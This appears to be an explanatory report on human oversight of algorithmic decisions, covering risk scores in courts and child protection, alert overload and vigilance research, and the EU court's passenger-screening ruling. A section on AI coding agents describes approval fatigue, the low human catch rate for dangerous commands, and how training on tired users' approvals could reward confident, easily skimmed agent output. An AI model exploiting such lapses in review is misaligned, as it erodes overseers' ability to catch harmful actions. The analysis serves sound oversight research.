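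Participants also had little insight into how fair their model was or how much it influenced them. Those with the generic model rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs, and people who reported relying on the advice were no more likely to have followed it. Under the AI Act, reviewers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but an agency can't find out whether its officers are aware of it by asking them.

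The finding that professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers after the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. The official summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports the finding without saying how few people it came from. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common the attitude is, but it would not be surprising in a public body. A border officer whose managers count seizures has a reason to keep an alert that leads to seizures, whatever its effect on a particular group.

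### Why a blind model can leave prejudice intact

The Germans' lasting preference for Germans fits a mathematical argument in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021). A model that decides alone, without access to the protected characteristic, treats people who are otherwise alike in the same way. But if a person decides after seeing the model's prediction, hiding the characteristic from the model can leave the gap between groups unchanged, or make it larger than if the model had used the characteristic.

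Suppose an officer believes that, among travellers with a certain route and ticket, 10 percent from group A and 2 percent from group B carry contraband. The real figure is 4 percent for both. If the groups are equally large, the officer expects 6 percent overall. A model that ignores group membership reports 4 percent, and the officer trusts it. If the officer is equally unsure about both groups, they will lower both estimates by two points, to 8 percent and zero. The overall figure is now right, but the officer still believes there is an eight-point difference that doesn't exist. Separate figures for the two groups would have corrected that belief.

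Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test from their age, gender and education. Each participant saw the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants on the whole predicted that men would do better. When it covered only the person's own gender, the predicted difference almost disappeared, though the women had in fact done better. The researchers call these results preliminary. They attribute the error to participants misunderstanding how education relates to maths scores in each gender, and found little sign that participants predicted lower scores for women than for men with the same profile.

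Border agencies still have reasons to keep ethnicity out of their models. The law often forbids its use, and the Joint Research Centre's generic model shows that a model given people's gender can recommend men over women. An agency could instead show its officers, during training, how often searches of each ethnic group found something.

### Overrides in courts and child protection

In the real decisions that researchers have studied, overrides sometimes widened the gap between groups and sometimes narrowed it.

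Kentucky's judges already saw defendants' risk levels when a law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money for bail from anyone with a low or moderate score. Judges remained free to require it. Before the law, Black and white defendants in this range received lenient bail, meaning bail without a money requirement, about equally often. Afterwards, Albright found, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Because white defendants had lower scores, they would have received lenient bail 3.3 points more often than Black defendants across all risk levels if judges had followed every recommendation, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

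It would be natural to conclude that judges forgave white defendants and not Black ones. However, about three quarters of the difference disappeared when Albright compared defendants who had come before the same judge. Judges with many Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation in all their cases. For every ten percentage points more Black defendants a judge saw, the response was about four points weaker. A judge could treat everyone in the courtroom alike and still contribute to a racial gap across the state. (The abstract and introduction of Albright's 2025 version of the paper no longer mention the racial comparison, so it deserves some caution.)

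Virginia's courts began using a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial gaps in sentencing across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score, both because Black defendants had higher scores and because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

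The same judges protected young defendants. Youth counted as a strong sign of risk in the score, so following it fully would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges often declined to follow it, and the rise was only 4 points. The prediction wasn't mistaken, since young people do reoffend more, but courts have long considered the young less blameworthy, and the score didn't account for blame. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and they think the judges' leniency towards the young is part of the reason.

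Experiments by Green and his colleague Yiling Chen in 2019 are consistent with the racial results from Kentucky. They asked online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, with or without a risk score. Seeing the score led the workers to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction", because it arises from how people use the score and wouldn't show up in a test of the score alone. The workers had none of a judge's training or responsibility.

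The best evidence that reviewers can narrow a racial gap comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners also coped well with the faulty risk tool. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of the screeners' decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of cases it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The screeners' decisions reduced the difference to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for factors the algorithm couldn't take into account.

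| Decision and groups compared | Gap if people had followed the model | Gap after people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail in Kentucky, white and Black defendants | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Relative rise in incarceration in Virginia, young and older defendants | 15 points | 4 points |
| Investigations in Allegheny County, Black and white children | 20 points | 9 points |

Allegheny's screeners worked in one office under the same supervisors and had information from the caller that the algorithm lacked. Kentucky's judges were elected, sat in different counties and usually decided bail in minutes. These differences may explain the opposite results, but nobody has tested them separately.

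The gap would also have narrowed if the Allegheny screeners had ignored serious reports about Black children, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily a better result. Cheng and colleagues' findings were less clear on accuracy than on disparity, so the case for the screeners rests partly on the earlier evidence that they could recognise families whose scores were too low.

The table compares people using a model with the model alone. Stevenson and Doleac point out that an agency deciding whether to introduce a model should compare the model's results with those of people working without one, who may also discriminate. A reviewer can make decisions less equal than the model alone would and still leave them more equal than they were before the agency introduced the model.

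### Does an officer's experience just replace one bias with another?

The EU's highest court wants people to set or check the criteria for screening air passengers, and lets them draw on officials' experience. Gerards objects that officers are prone to stereotypes too, so "one risk of discrimination is simply replaced by another one". She also sees no reason to assume that profiling by people would produce fewer false alerts or be easier to understand.

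Her argument is stronger than a general warning about prejudice, because officers gain their experience from the people they search. If they have mostly searched one group, most of the contraband they remember will have come from that group. The model learned from records of the same searches. When an officer checks its alerts against experience, both may reflect the same skewed history, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the alerts are right.

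A model is also easier to test for discrimination than an officer. An agency can run the model twice on the same file, changing only the nationality or home district, and see whether the score changes. With an officer, the first reading may influence the second, so the agency would have to give matched files to different officers and compare the averages.

The reply to Gerards is that officers don't only apply general impressions. They can also find exonerating facts, which point to a traveller's innocence and are missing from the data. Suppose a model adds points for tickets paid for in cash, and one immigrant community buys most of its tickets in cash from a neighbourhood travel agency. The model will flag members of that community too often. An officer who asks about the payment, and knows the agency, can see that paying in cash is no reason for suspicion. For that traveller, the officer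 has undone the effect of a proxy without knowing that the model relied on it.

This is a real contribution, and the Allegheny screeners seem to have made it regularly. But it depends on officers asking everyone for an explanation. If they ask only travellers who remind them of themselves, and send the others straight to a search, exonerating facts will mainly help those who needed help least. In Virginia's most responsive courts, judges were more often lenient towards high-scoring defendants who were white. Even if a model is even-handed, searches can be unequal when reviewers dismiss one group's false alerts more often than another's.

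Exonerating facts also do nothing about smugglers from group B whom the model overlooks, since officers who review only alerts never meet them.

Gerards is therefore right that human intervention isn't a sufficient guarantee against discrimination. That doesn't mean it is worthless, and she doesn't claim so. She puts more trust in the procedural safeguards that the court added, such as clear and objective criteria for the check, documentation of how the agency processed the data, and access for courts and supervisory authorities.

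### What one reviewer can do and what takes the whole record

An individual officer can correct records and refuse to act on a forbidden reason. The officer can also ask every traveller with a similar alert the same questions, so that the chance to explain depends less on the officer's sympathy. Writing down the reason for each decision helps too, mostly because it lets someone else compare the decisions later.

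That comparison requires many cases. Suppose an agency takes 400 alerts with similar scores, half about group A and half about group B. Officers dismissed 60 of the alerts about group A and 30 of those about group B, and searched everyone else. They may have favoured group A, or more of the alerts about group B may have been correct. The search results can help show which. If officers found contraband on 14 of the 140 people searched from group A, or 10 percent, and on 5 of the 170 from group B, or 3 percent, they were probably searching group B on weaker grounds. With only five finds in group B, the agency should collect more cases before it accuses anyone.

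The agency must also compare offices with each other. Checking each Kentucky judge separately for unequal treatment would have missed most of the gap that Albright found. The agency needs to know which group people belong to as well, because it can't measure ethnic disparities if it doesn't record ethnicity.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined decisions of people and models, since testing the model alone misses any discrimination the reviewers add. They also recommend that reviewers justify their overrides and see data on their own performance and biases. The small parole experiment described earlier offers some support for giving reviewers such data, because its participants decided more fairly after seeing charts of the AI's bias. An officer who learns that searches of group B keep finding nothing has a reason to look harder for an innocent explanation the next time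 the model flags someone from that group.

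## What happens when there are too many alerts to check?

Looking for an innocent explanation takes time. A model that screens a whole population can produce more alerts than an office has time to read, even if it is rarely wrong about any one person.

### Why most alerts about rare offences are false

Suppose 10 million travellers cross a border in a year and 100 of them are couriers for a trafficking ring. The base rate, meaning the share of all people screened who really are couriers, is 1 in 100,000. A model flags 90 percent of the couriers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. (These figures are illustrative. In the EU's actual screening of air passengers, most automated matches also turned out to be wrong, though by a smaller margin.)

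The model produces 90 correct alerts. It also flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,999,900 travellers, or about 50,000 people, so only one alert in 557 is genuine. In general:

share of alerts that are genuine = *p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of genuine cases that the model flags, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *p* is this small, the share of alerts that are genuine depends almost entirely on *f*. Even if the model caught all 100 couriers, only one alert in 501 would be genuine. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise that share to one in 57, even without catching more couriers.

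| False-positive rate | False alerts | Genuine alerts | Hours at 20 minutes per alert | Hours at 2 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,557 | 166,700 | 16,700 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1 in 557 | 16,700 | 1,670 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 57 | 1,700 | 170 |
| 0.005% | 500 | 1 in 7 | 200 | 20 |

If an officer works 1,600 hours a year, checking the alerts from the model with a 0.5 percent false-positive rate takes about ten officers at 20 minutes per alert, or one officer at two minutes. A manager with a tight budget may want to save the nine salaries, but in two minutes an officer can do little more than read the screen. Twenty minutes is enough to search a database and phone a hotel, which could show that an alert is false.

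The agency could raise the threshold instead. Suppose this lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, but the model flags only 60 of the couriers. The agency gets about 10,060 alerts, of which one in 168 is genuine, and two officers can give each alert 20 minutes. But 30 more couriers cross the border without an alert.

Network-security analysts already work under similar conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false, in a monotonous job that demands sustained attention.

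If ten officers share the 50,090 alerts, each handles about 5,000 a year. Nine of those are genuine, so an officer would meet a courier roughly every six weeks. An officer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a "Clock Test" in which a pointer moved one step every second, and participants had to report when it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes.

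The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that observers' detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments found a similar decline, known as the vigilance decrement. At least half of the loss typically comes in the first 15 minutes, and the decline is steeper when events follow each other quickly.

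Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. Warning participants that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals had no effect. A telephone message encouraging them to try harder did help, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call as an interruption, like a break. They report that urging people to be attentive made no difference. An agency therefore can't expect to keep its officers alert just by reminding them what is at stake.

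Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may see it as well as before but want stronger evidence before they report it. Klein and Feltmate describe recent challenges to the first explanation and add that some observers may stop looking at the display.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as being able to keep watch over one's surroundings and notice important signals that seldom appear. This definition fits a supervisor who watches a stream of alerts for signs of trouble better than it fits an officer who must decide on each file before the next appears. The officer's job is closer to a visual search, in which people can look for as long as they like but still miss rare targets.

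### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 healthy ones into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The extra cases raised the share of cancers among screening images only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting.

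In their normal work, the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. In the session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 percent of the same cancers. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the second setting was an experiment, but they would probably try harder with what they believed were real patients.

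In laboratory studies, too, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in a simulated baggage check missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. In the border example, 0.18 percent of alerts are genuine.

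*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People distinguished rare targets from other items about as well as they did common targets, but they required much more evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, where a magnitude of 0.8 counts as large). Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so the average may overstate the true effect.

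If 556 of every 557 alerts are false, an officer is often right to demand more evidence before believing one. This spares innocent travellers a search, but it also makes the officer more likely to dismiss a courier whose file looks only slightly suspicious. With the same two minutes and the same screen, the officer can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Better evidence could reduce both, but it takes time to collect.

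Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. This complicates the earlier finding that people working with AI seemed to do better in experiments that gave them feedback. Officers need to learn what a genuine case looks like, but repeated "false alert" messages mainly teach them that genuine cases are rare.

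Several attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experimental changes, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these also caused more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses. Mind wandering may be another cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their study of 60 people to it.

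All of these participants searched images, whereas an officer reviewing an alert reads records and may talk to the traveller. The effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller in that work, but the officer has the same reason to expect to find nothing.

Just as officers may learn to dismiss a bad model's alerts without reading them, they may learn to confirm a good model's alerts unread after a long run of correct ones. A reviewer who has confirmed 500 good recommendations expects the next one to be good too, and now has to spot a rare error. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on tools that gave people direct answers. People relied on the tools more over time and were less able to detect even obvious errors when the tools later gave wrong guidance.

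### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who has stopped practising a task may also become worse at judging it. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that an experienced plant operator who only watches an automated process may become inexperienced. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

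Bainbridge also worried that later operators could not be expected to have the skills of the first people to monitor an automated plant, who had previously run it by hand and were "riding on their skills". Classroom teaching wouldn't replace this experience, because people develop such knowledge by using it and seeing what works. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

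The best recent measurements come from studies of doctors who examine the bowel for growths, and the two main studies disagree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Budzyń and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI that points out possible growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

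Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
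| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last, so there was no sign that the AI had taught the doctors anything lasting or harmed their skills. But with 13 doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate loss.

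The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI in other examinations and may have got used to waiting for its prompts, while the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. Both studies cover months or a few years. All the doctors had learned to do the examination before they used the AI, so neither study tests Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn the job without automation.

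### AI agents and the approval button

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, may read a company's files, rewrite some of them and run commands on its computers. Many agents pause before a risky step to get the user's permission. The user has to judge a command that may depend on dozens of earlier steps, which the agent can produce faster than anyone can read.

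Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so, as with the override rates in Poland and Spain, this doesn't prove that users approve without looking. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

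Anthropic also measured a catch rate by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

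The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also about to replace most permission requests with the automated check, and had an interest in showing that the check was better. Even so, the gap is very large, and the fall after 50 requests is what one would expect from research on vigilance and rare targets.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to supervise the agent while getting a job done. Repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice in finding evidence and weighing alternatives.

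They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next user's review even more superficial.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise each of its actions, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired users may not read them.

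Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that attention declines within a session. The evidence on lasting loss of skill is mixed, as the studies of doctors show. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential", but their warning would still matter to a welfare office that let an agent collect a claimant's records, write the summary and propose a decision. The officer who approved the decision would be relying on the agent's account of the evidence as well as its conclusion.

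### Can people review only the cases that matter?

An office can let the system handle routine cases and refer uncertain or serious ones to a person, so that nobody has to check every alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

Some evidence suggests that people review requests more carefully when a system asks less often and about bigger decisions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it submits for approval. Plans are also easier to disagree with, since the user may want something different, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

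Under the new default, the automated check lets safe commands through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who leaves three or four sessions running at once but returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code.

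Selective referral can also make the reviewer's task easier. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and refers the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If those 200 include 80 of the wrong outputs, two in five of the cases the reviewer reads contain a mistake, instead of one in ten. The reviewer then has a fifth as many cases to read and less reason to expect each one to be correct.

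This works only if the model's uncertainty scores tend to be higher when its outputs are wrong. If the scores are unrelated to its mistakes, the 200 referred cases will contain about 20 of the 100 wrong outputs, and the other 80 will take effect without review. This could have happened with the faulty risk tool in Allegheny County. An uncertainty score based on the same wrong data might have shown nothing unusual, and the wrongly scored calls would then never have reached the screeners.

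A model's confidence scores are also likely to be misleading when conditions change. If smugglers start using a route that previously carried only holidaymakers, a model trained on older data may label the route safe with high confidence. It would then refer few of those travellers to officers just when officers most need to look at them.

A referral system can miss dangerous cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too. If the testers had also reviewed everything, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. The agent's users would therefore have lost very little in this experiment by leaving the routine requests to the check.

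An office can choose which cases to refer to an officer by what is at stake rather than by the model's confidence. It might require an officer to examine every proposed arrest or benefit cut, however sure the model is. The rule is easy to apply because the office knows the consequence in advance. But it reduces the workload only if serious consequences are uncommon, and in the border example all 50,090 alerts could lead to the same intrusive search.

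The office must also decide what to do with the alerts it doesn't send for review. Suppose the border agency reviews only the 5,000 alerts with the highest scores, which takes one officer about a year at 20 minutes each. If it lets the other 45,090 travellers go, it misses any couriers among them. If it searches them all without an officer's review, about 45,000 of the people it searches will be innocent, and in Europe it might have to defend those searches as solely automated decisions.

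## What did the EU's highest court decide about screening air passengers?

In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a system that screens everyone who flies between the EU and the rest of the world. Most of the system's matches are wrong. The judges let it continue, provided that an officer properly reviews every match. The case, *Ligue des droits humains*, concerned inaccurate matches, opaque models and human review.

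In July 2017, the Ligue, a Belgian human rights group, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to review a December 2016 law that carried out an EU directive on passenger data. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, so the group didn't need to find a passenger harmed by the screening. The Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice, mainly about whether the directive respected the rights to privacy and data protection.

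### From the booking to the match

Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines must send their booking records to a Passenger Information Unit, a national office that screens them for the police and other authorities. The directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and member states may add flights within it. Airlines send the records one to two days before departure. A record can show the passenger's route, luggage, method of payment and travel agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) notes that such data, taken together, may reveal a person's relationships, finances, diet or health.

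The unit's computers compare each record with databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports. They also compare it with "pre-determined criteria", which are combinations of facts that investigators associate with terrorism or serious crime. In a review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gave examples: a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay, or a ticket from an agency that traffickers use.

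When the computer finds a match, an officer in the unit must review it by hand. The unit may send the match to the police, customs or another authority only if the officer confirms it. That authority then decides whether to stop the passenger.

When a passenger matches a database entry, the officer mostly has to check whether the two are the same person. The Commission's example of a false match is a passenger who has the same name as a wanted person, and a date of birth or passport number can often tell them apart. A match with the criteria is closer to a prediction, because it suggests that someone the police don't know may be involved in a crime. The officer can look up the passenger's earlier flights, but a booking record will seldom prove the suspicion wrong.

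### How many matches officers discard

In 2019, according to the Commission, the computers flagged 0.59 percent of passengers and the units passed on 0.11 percent. So out of every 100,000 passengers, about 590 came to an officer's attention and officers dropped about 480 of them. The Court relied on this review when it put the share of incorrect matches in 2018 and 2019 at "at least five out of six". (The Commission's rounded percentages give 84 percent for 2018 and 81 percent for 2019, which is slightly under five in six.)

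Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) has published later figures in answers to members of parliament. *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) covers 2025.

| | Flagged, as a share of passengers | Passed on, as a share of passengers | Share of matches that officers discarded |
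|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 59% |

The lower German discard rate doesn't prove that the matches have become more accurate, because Germany counts cases while the Commission counts passengers. But officers who discard more than half of the computer's matches are clearly not approving everything.

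However, the discard rate, like any override rate, can't show whether officers discarded the right matches. Some discarded matches may have been correct. The Commission found that some units hold back correct matches when the person is wanted for an offence outside the directive.

We know little about the confirmed matches either. In 2025 German officers passed on 100,406 cases. Police and customs took 12,819 measures against passengers they found and identified as the wanted person, including 1,556 based on arrest warrants. But about three quarters of the referrals concerned objects rather than people, and the government has no analysis of what came of them. The Commission reported that authorities in one member state thought they had no legal basis for telling the unit how individual cases had turned out, so officers there could review matches for years without learning which of their decisions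 were right.

The German figures also show that the criteria, which Germany calls "patterns", rarely produce a match. They accounted for 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, or under 2 percent. The rest came from databases. The government doesn't report separately how many of the pattern cases officers confirmed. In October 2025 the unit was running 83 patterns, 53 of them for the Federal Police and 27 for customs. Seventeen had been in use for more than a year, the oldest since December 2021.

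### Why the Court accepted so many wrong matches

The judges called the screening a serious interference with privacy and data protection because it is continuous and covers people who are not suspected of anything. They then had to decide whether a system that is usually wrong about the people it flags can still be a suitable way to fight terrorism and serious crime.

In paragraph 123 they held that it can. False matches and missed offenders limit how suitable the system is, but it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. This test is easy to pass, because almost any mass screening will find somebody. There was also little evidence of the system's successes. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, objected in a letter that the Commission's review gave only a few case studies, despite the mass of data the units process.

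The court adds in paragraph 124 that, because so many matches are false, the suitability of the system "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people. Human review is therefore part of what makes the screening lawful. If the Ligue could show that officers in one country confirmed matches without checking them, it would have a good argument that both the individual decisions and the screening itself were unlawful there.

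The Court largely followed its Advocate General, Giovanni Pitruzzella, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. In January 2022 he had also found the general transfer and automated screening of passenger data compatible with fundamental rights, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19 Ligue des droits humains* (2022). He objected more to storing everyone's data, which he would have allowed in identifiable form only if there were a serious threat to national security.

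### Does the judgment ban every machine-learning model?

The directive allows units to use "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194 the Court concluded that this word rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')", which it described as "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". That process includes the criteria and their weights. Lawyers disagree about which models the ruling excludes.

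Suppose a unit trains a model on several years of passenger records, tests it, fixes its weights and has a committee approve it. The model applies the same rule to every passenger until people decide to retrain it. On a narrow interpretation of the ruling, the unit may use this model because its criteria are set in advance and can't change without human review. Under that interpretation, only a model that keeps adjusting its own weights while in use would be illegal.

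A broader interpretation draws on the Court's reasons. In paragraph 195, the judges worried that because artificial intelligence is opaque, people might be unable to understand why a program had produced a match. Reviewing matches individually could then become pointless, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy because they couldn't show that a result was discriminatory. Freezing a model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because a complex model is just as hard to understand after training ends. The Court also put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as though the terms meant the same thing, although many machine-learning models stop learning before they are used.

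Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, comes closer to the broader view. She understands the judgment to permit models built from coded rules that people designed, but not self-learning algorithms, which extract patterns from data themselves. The legal scholars Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula call the ban's exact scope "debatable" in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Advocate General's opinion doesn't settle the matter, since he excluded "(at least some)" machine-learning systems, according to a summary in Verfassungsblog (2022).

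| Screening method | Can it change without human review? | Can people see why it produced a match? | Is it lawful under paragraphs 194 and 195? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria written by staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short points system learned from data, then fixed | No | Yes | Probably, unless the ban covers everything learned from data |
| Complex model learned from data, then fixed | No | Often not | Disputed |
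| Model that adjusts itself while in use | Yes | Often not | No |

The narrow interpretation fits the wording of paragraph 194 better. But it would help an agency with a complex model less than it seems, because other parts of the judgment also require reasons. An officer needs grounds for a reasonable suspicion before passing a match on, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work, and a judge must be able to examine them. An agency that can't explain its model would struggle to meet these requirements even if paragraph 194 didn't apply.

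The dispute therefore matters most for the points system in the second row. A unit could print the whole rule on one page, so the Court's concern about opacity hardly applies, but a ban on everything learned from data would still prohibit the system.

The Court's claim that opacity could make review pointless is convincing when a passenger matches the criteria, because the officer has little to check except the reason for the suspicion. The claim is much weaker for database matches, which an officer can check against identity records.

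### Proxies and facts in the passenger's favour

The directive forbids criteria based on race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and several other characteristics. National authorities told the Commission that their systems block or delete such data, and the Commission concluded that nobody could design criteria based on ethnicity or religion. That conclusion overlooks proxy discrimination, because, as Thönnes and Vavoula point out, a passenger's address can stand in for religion or ethnic origin.

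The Court's ban also covers indirect discrimination, at least on paper. Under paragraph 197, even neutrally worded criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A rule that selected passengers from two districts could therefore break the law even if nobody had entered their ethnicity.

But a unit can't easily find out whether its criteria have this effect, because it isn't allowed to process data that reveal ethnicity. It could get a rough answer by running the criteria on old bookings and comparing the addresses they select with census figures for each district. The judgment requires units to look for discriminatory results but doesn't explain how to measure them.

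Paragraph 199 lets units consider how people behave when they prepare and make a journey, if the authorities' experience links that behaviour to serious crime. Gerards's objection that this experience may also be biased applies here. Under paragraph 200, the criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances.

Suppose a criterion selects passengers who pay €400 extra to fly from Bogotá to Brussels through a third city. A four-day stopover is an ordinary reason to take that route, so the criterion could leave out anyone whose booking includes one. The computer would then apply to every passenger a check that a careful officer would make. This is especially useful because the officer in the unit normally sees only data and can't ask for an explanation, but it works only for facts that appear in the data.

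### What the officer and the passenger must get

Paragraphs 205 and 206 require each member state to write clear and precise rules for the review, partly so that officers in the same unit treat similar cases alike. The unit must give its officers objective criteria for deciding whether the person may really be involved in a relevant offence and whether the screening was free of discrimination. It must also have the staff and equipment the review needs.

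Paragraph 204 of the judgment may contain the most useful rule for an individual officer. The unit must not pass on a match if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory. An officer who is still unsure after reviewing a file therefore has to drop the match. This works against automation bias, because the computer's match isn't by itself a reason for suspicion.

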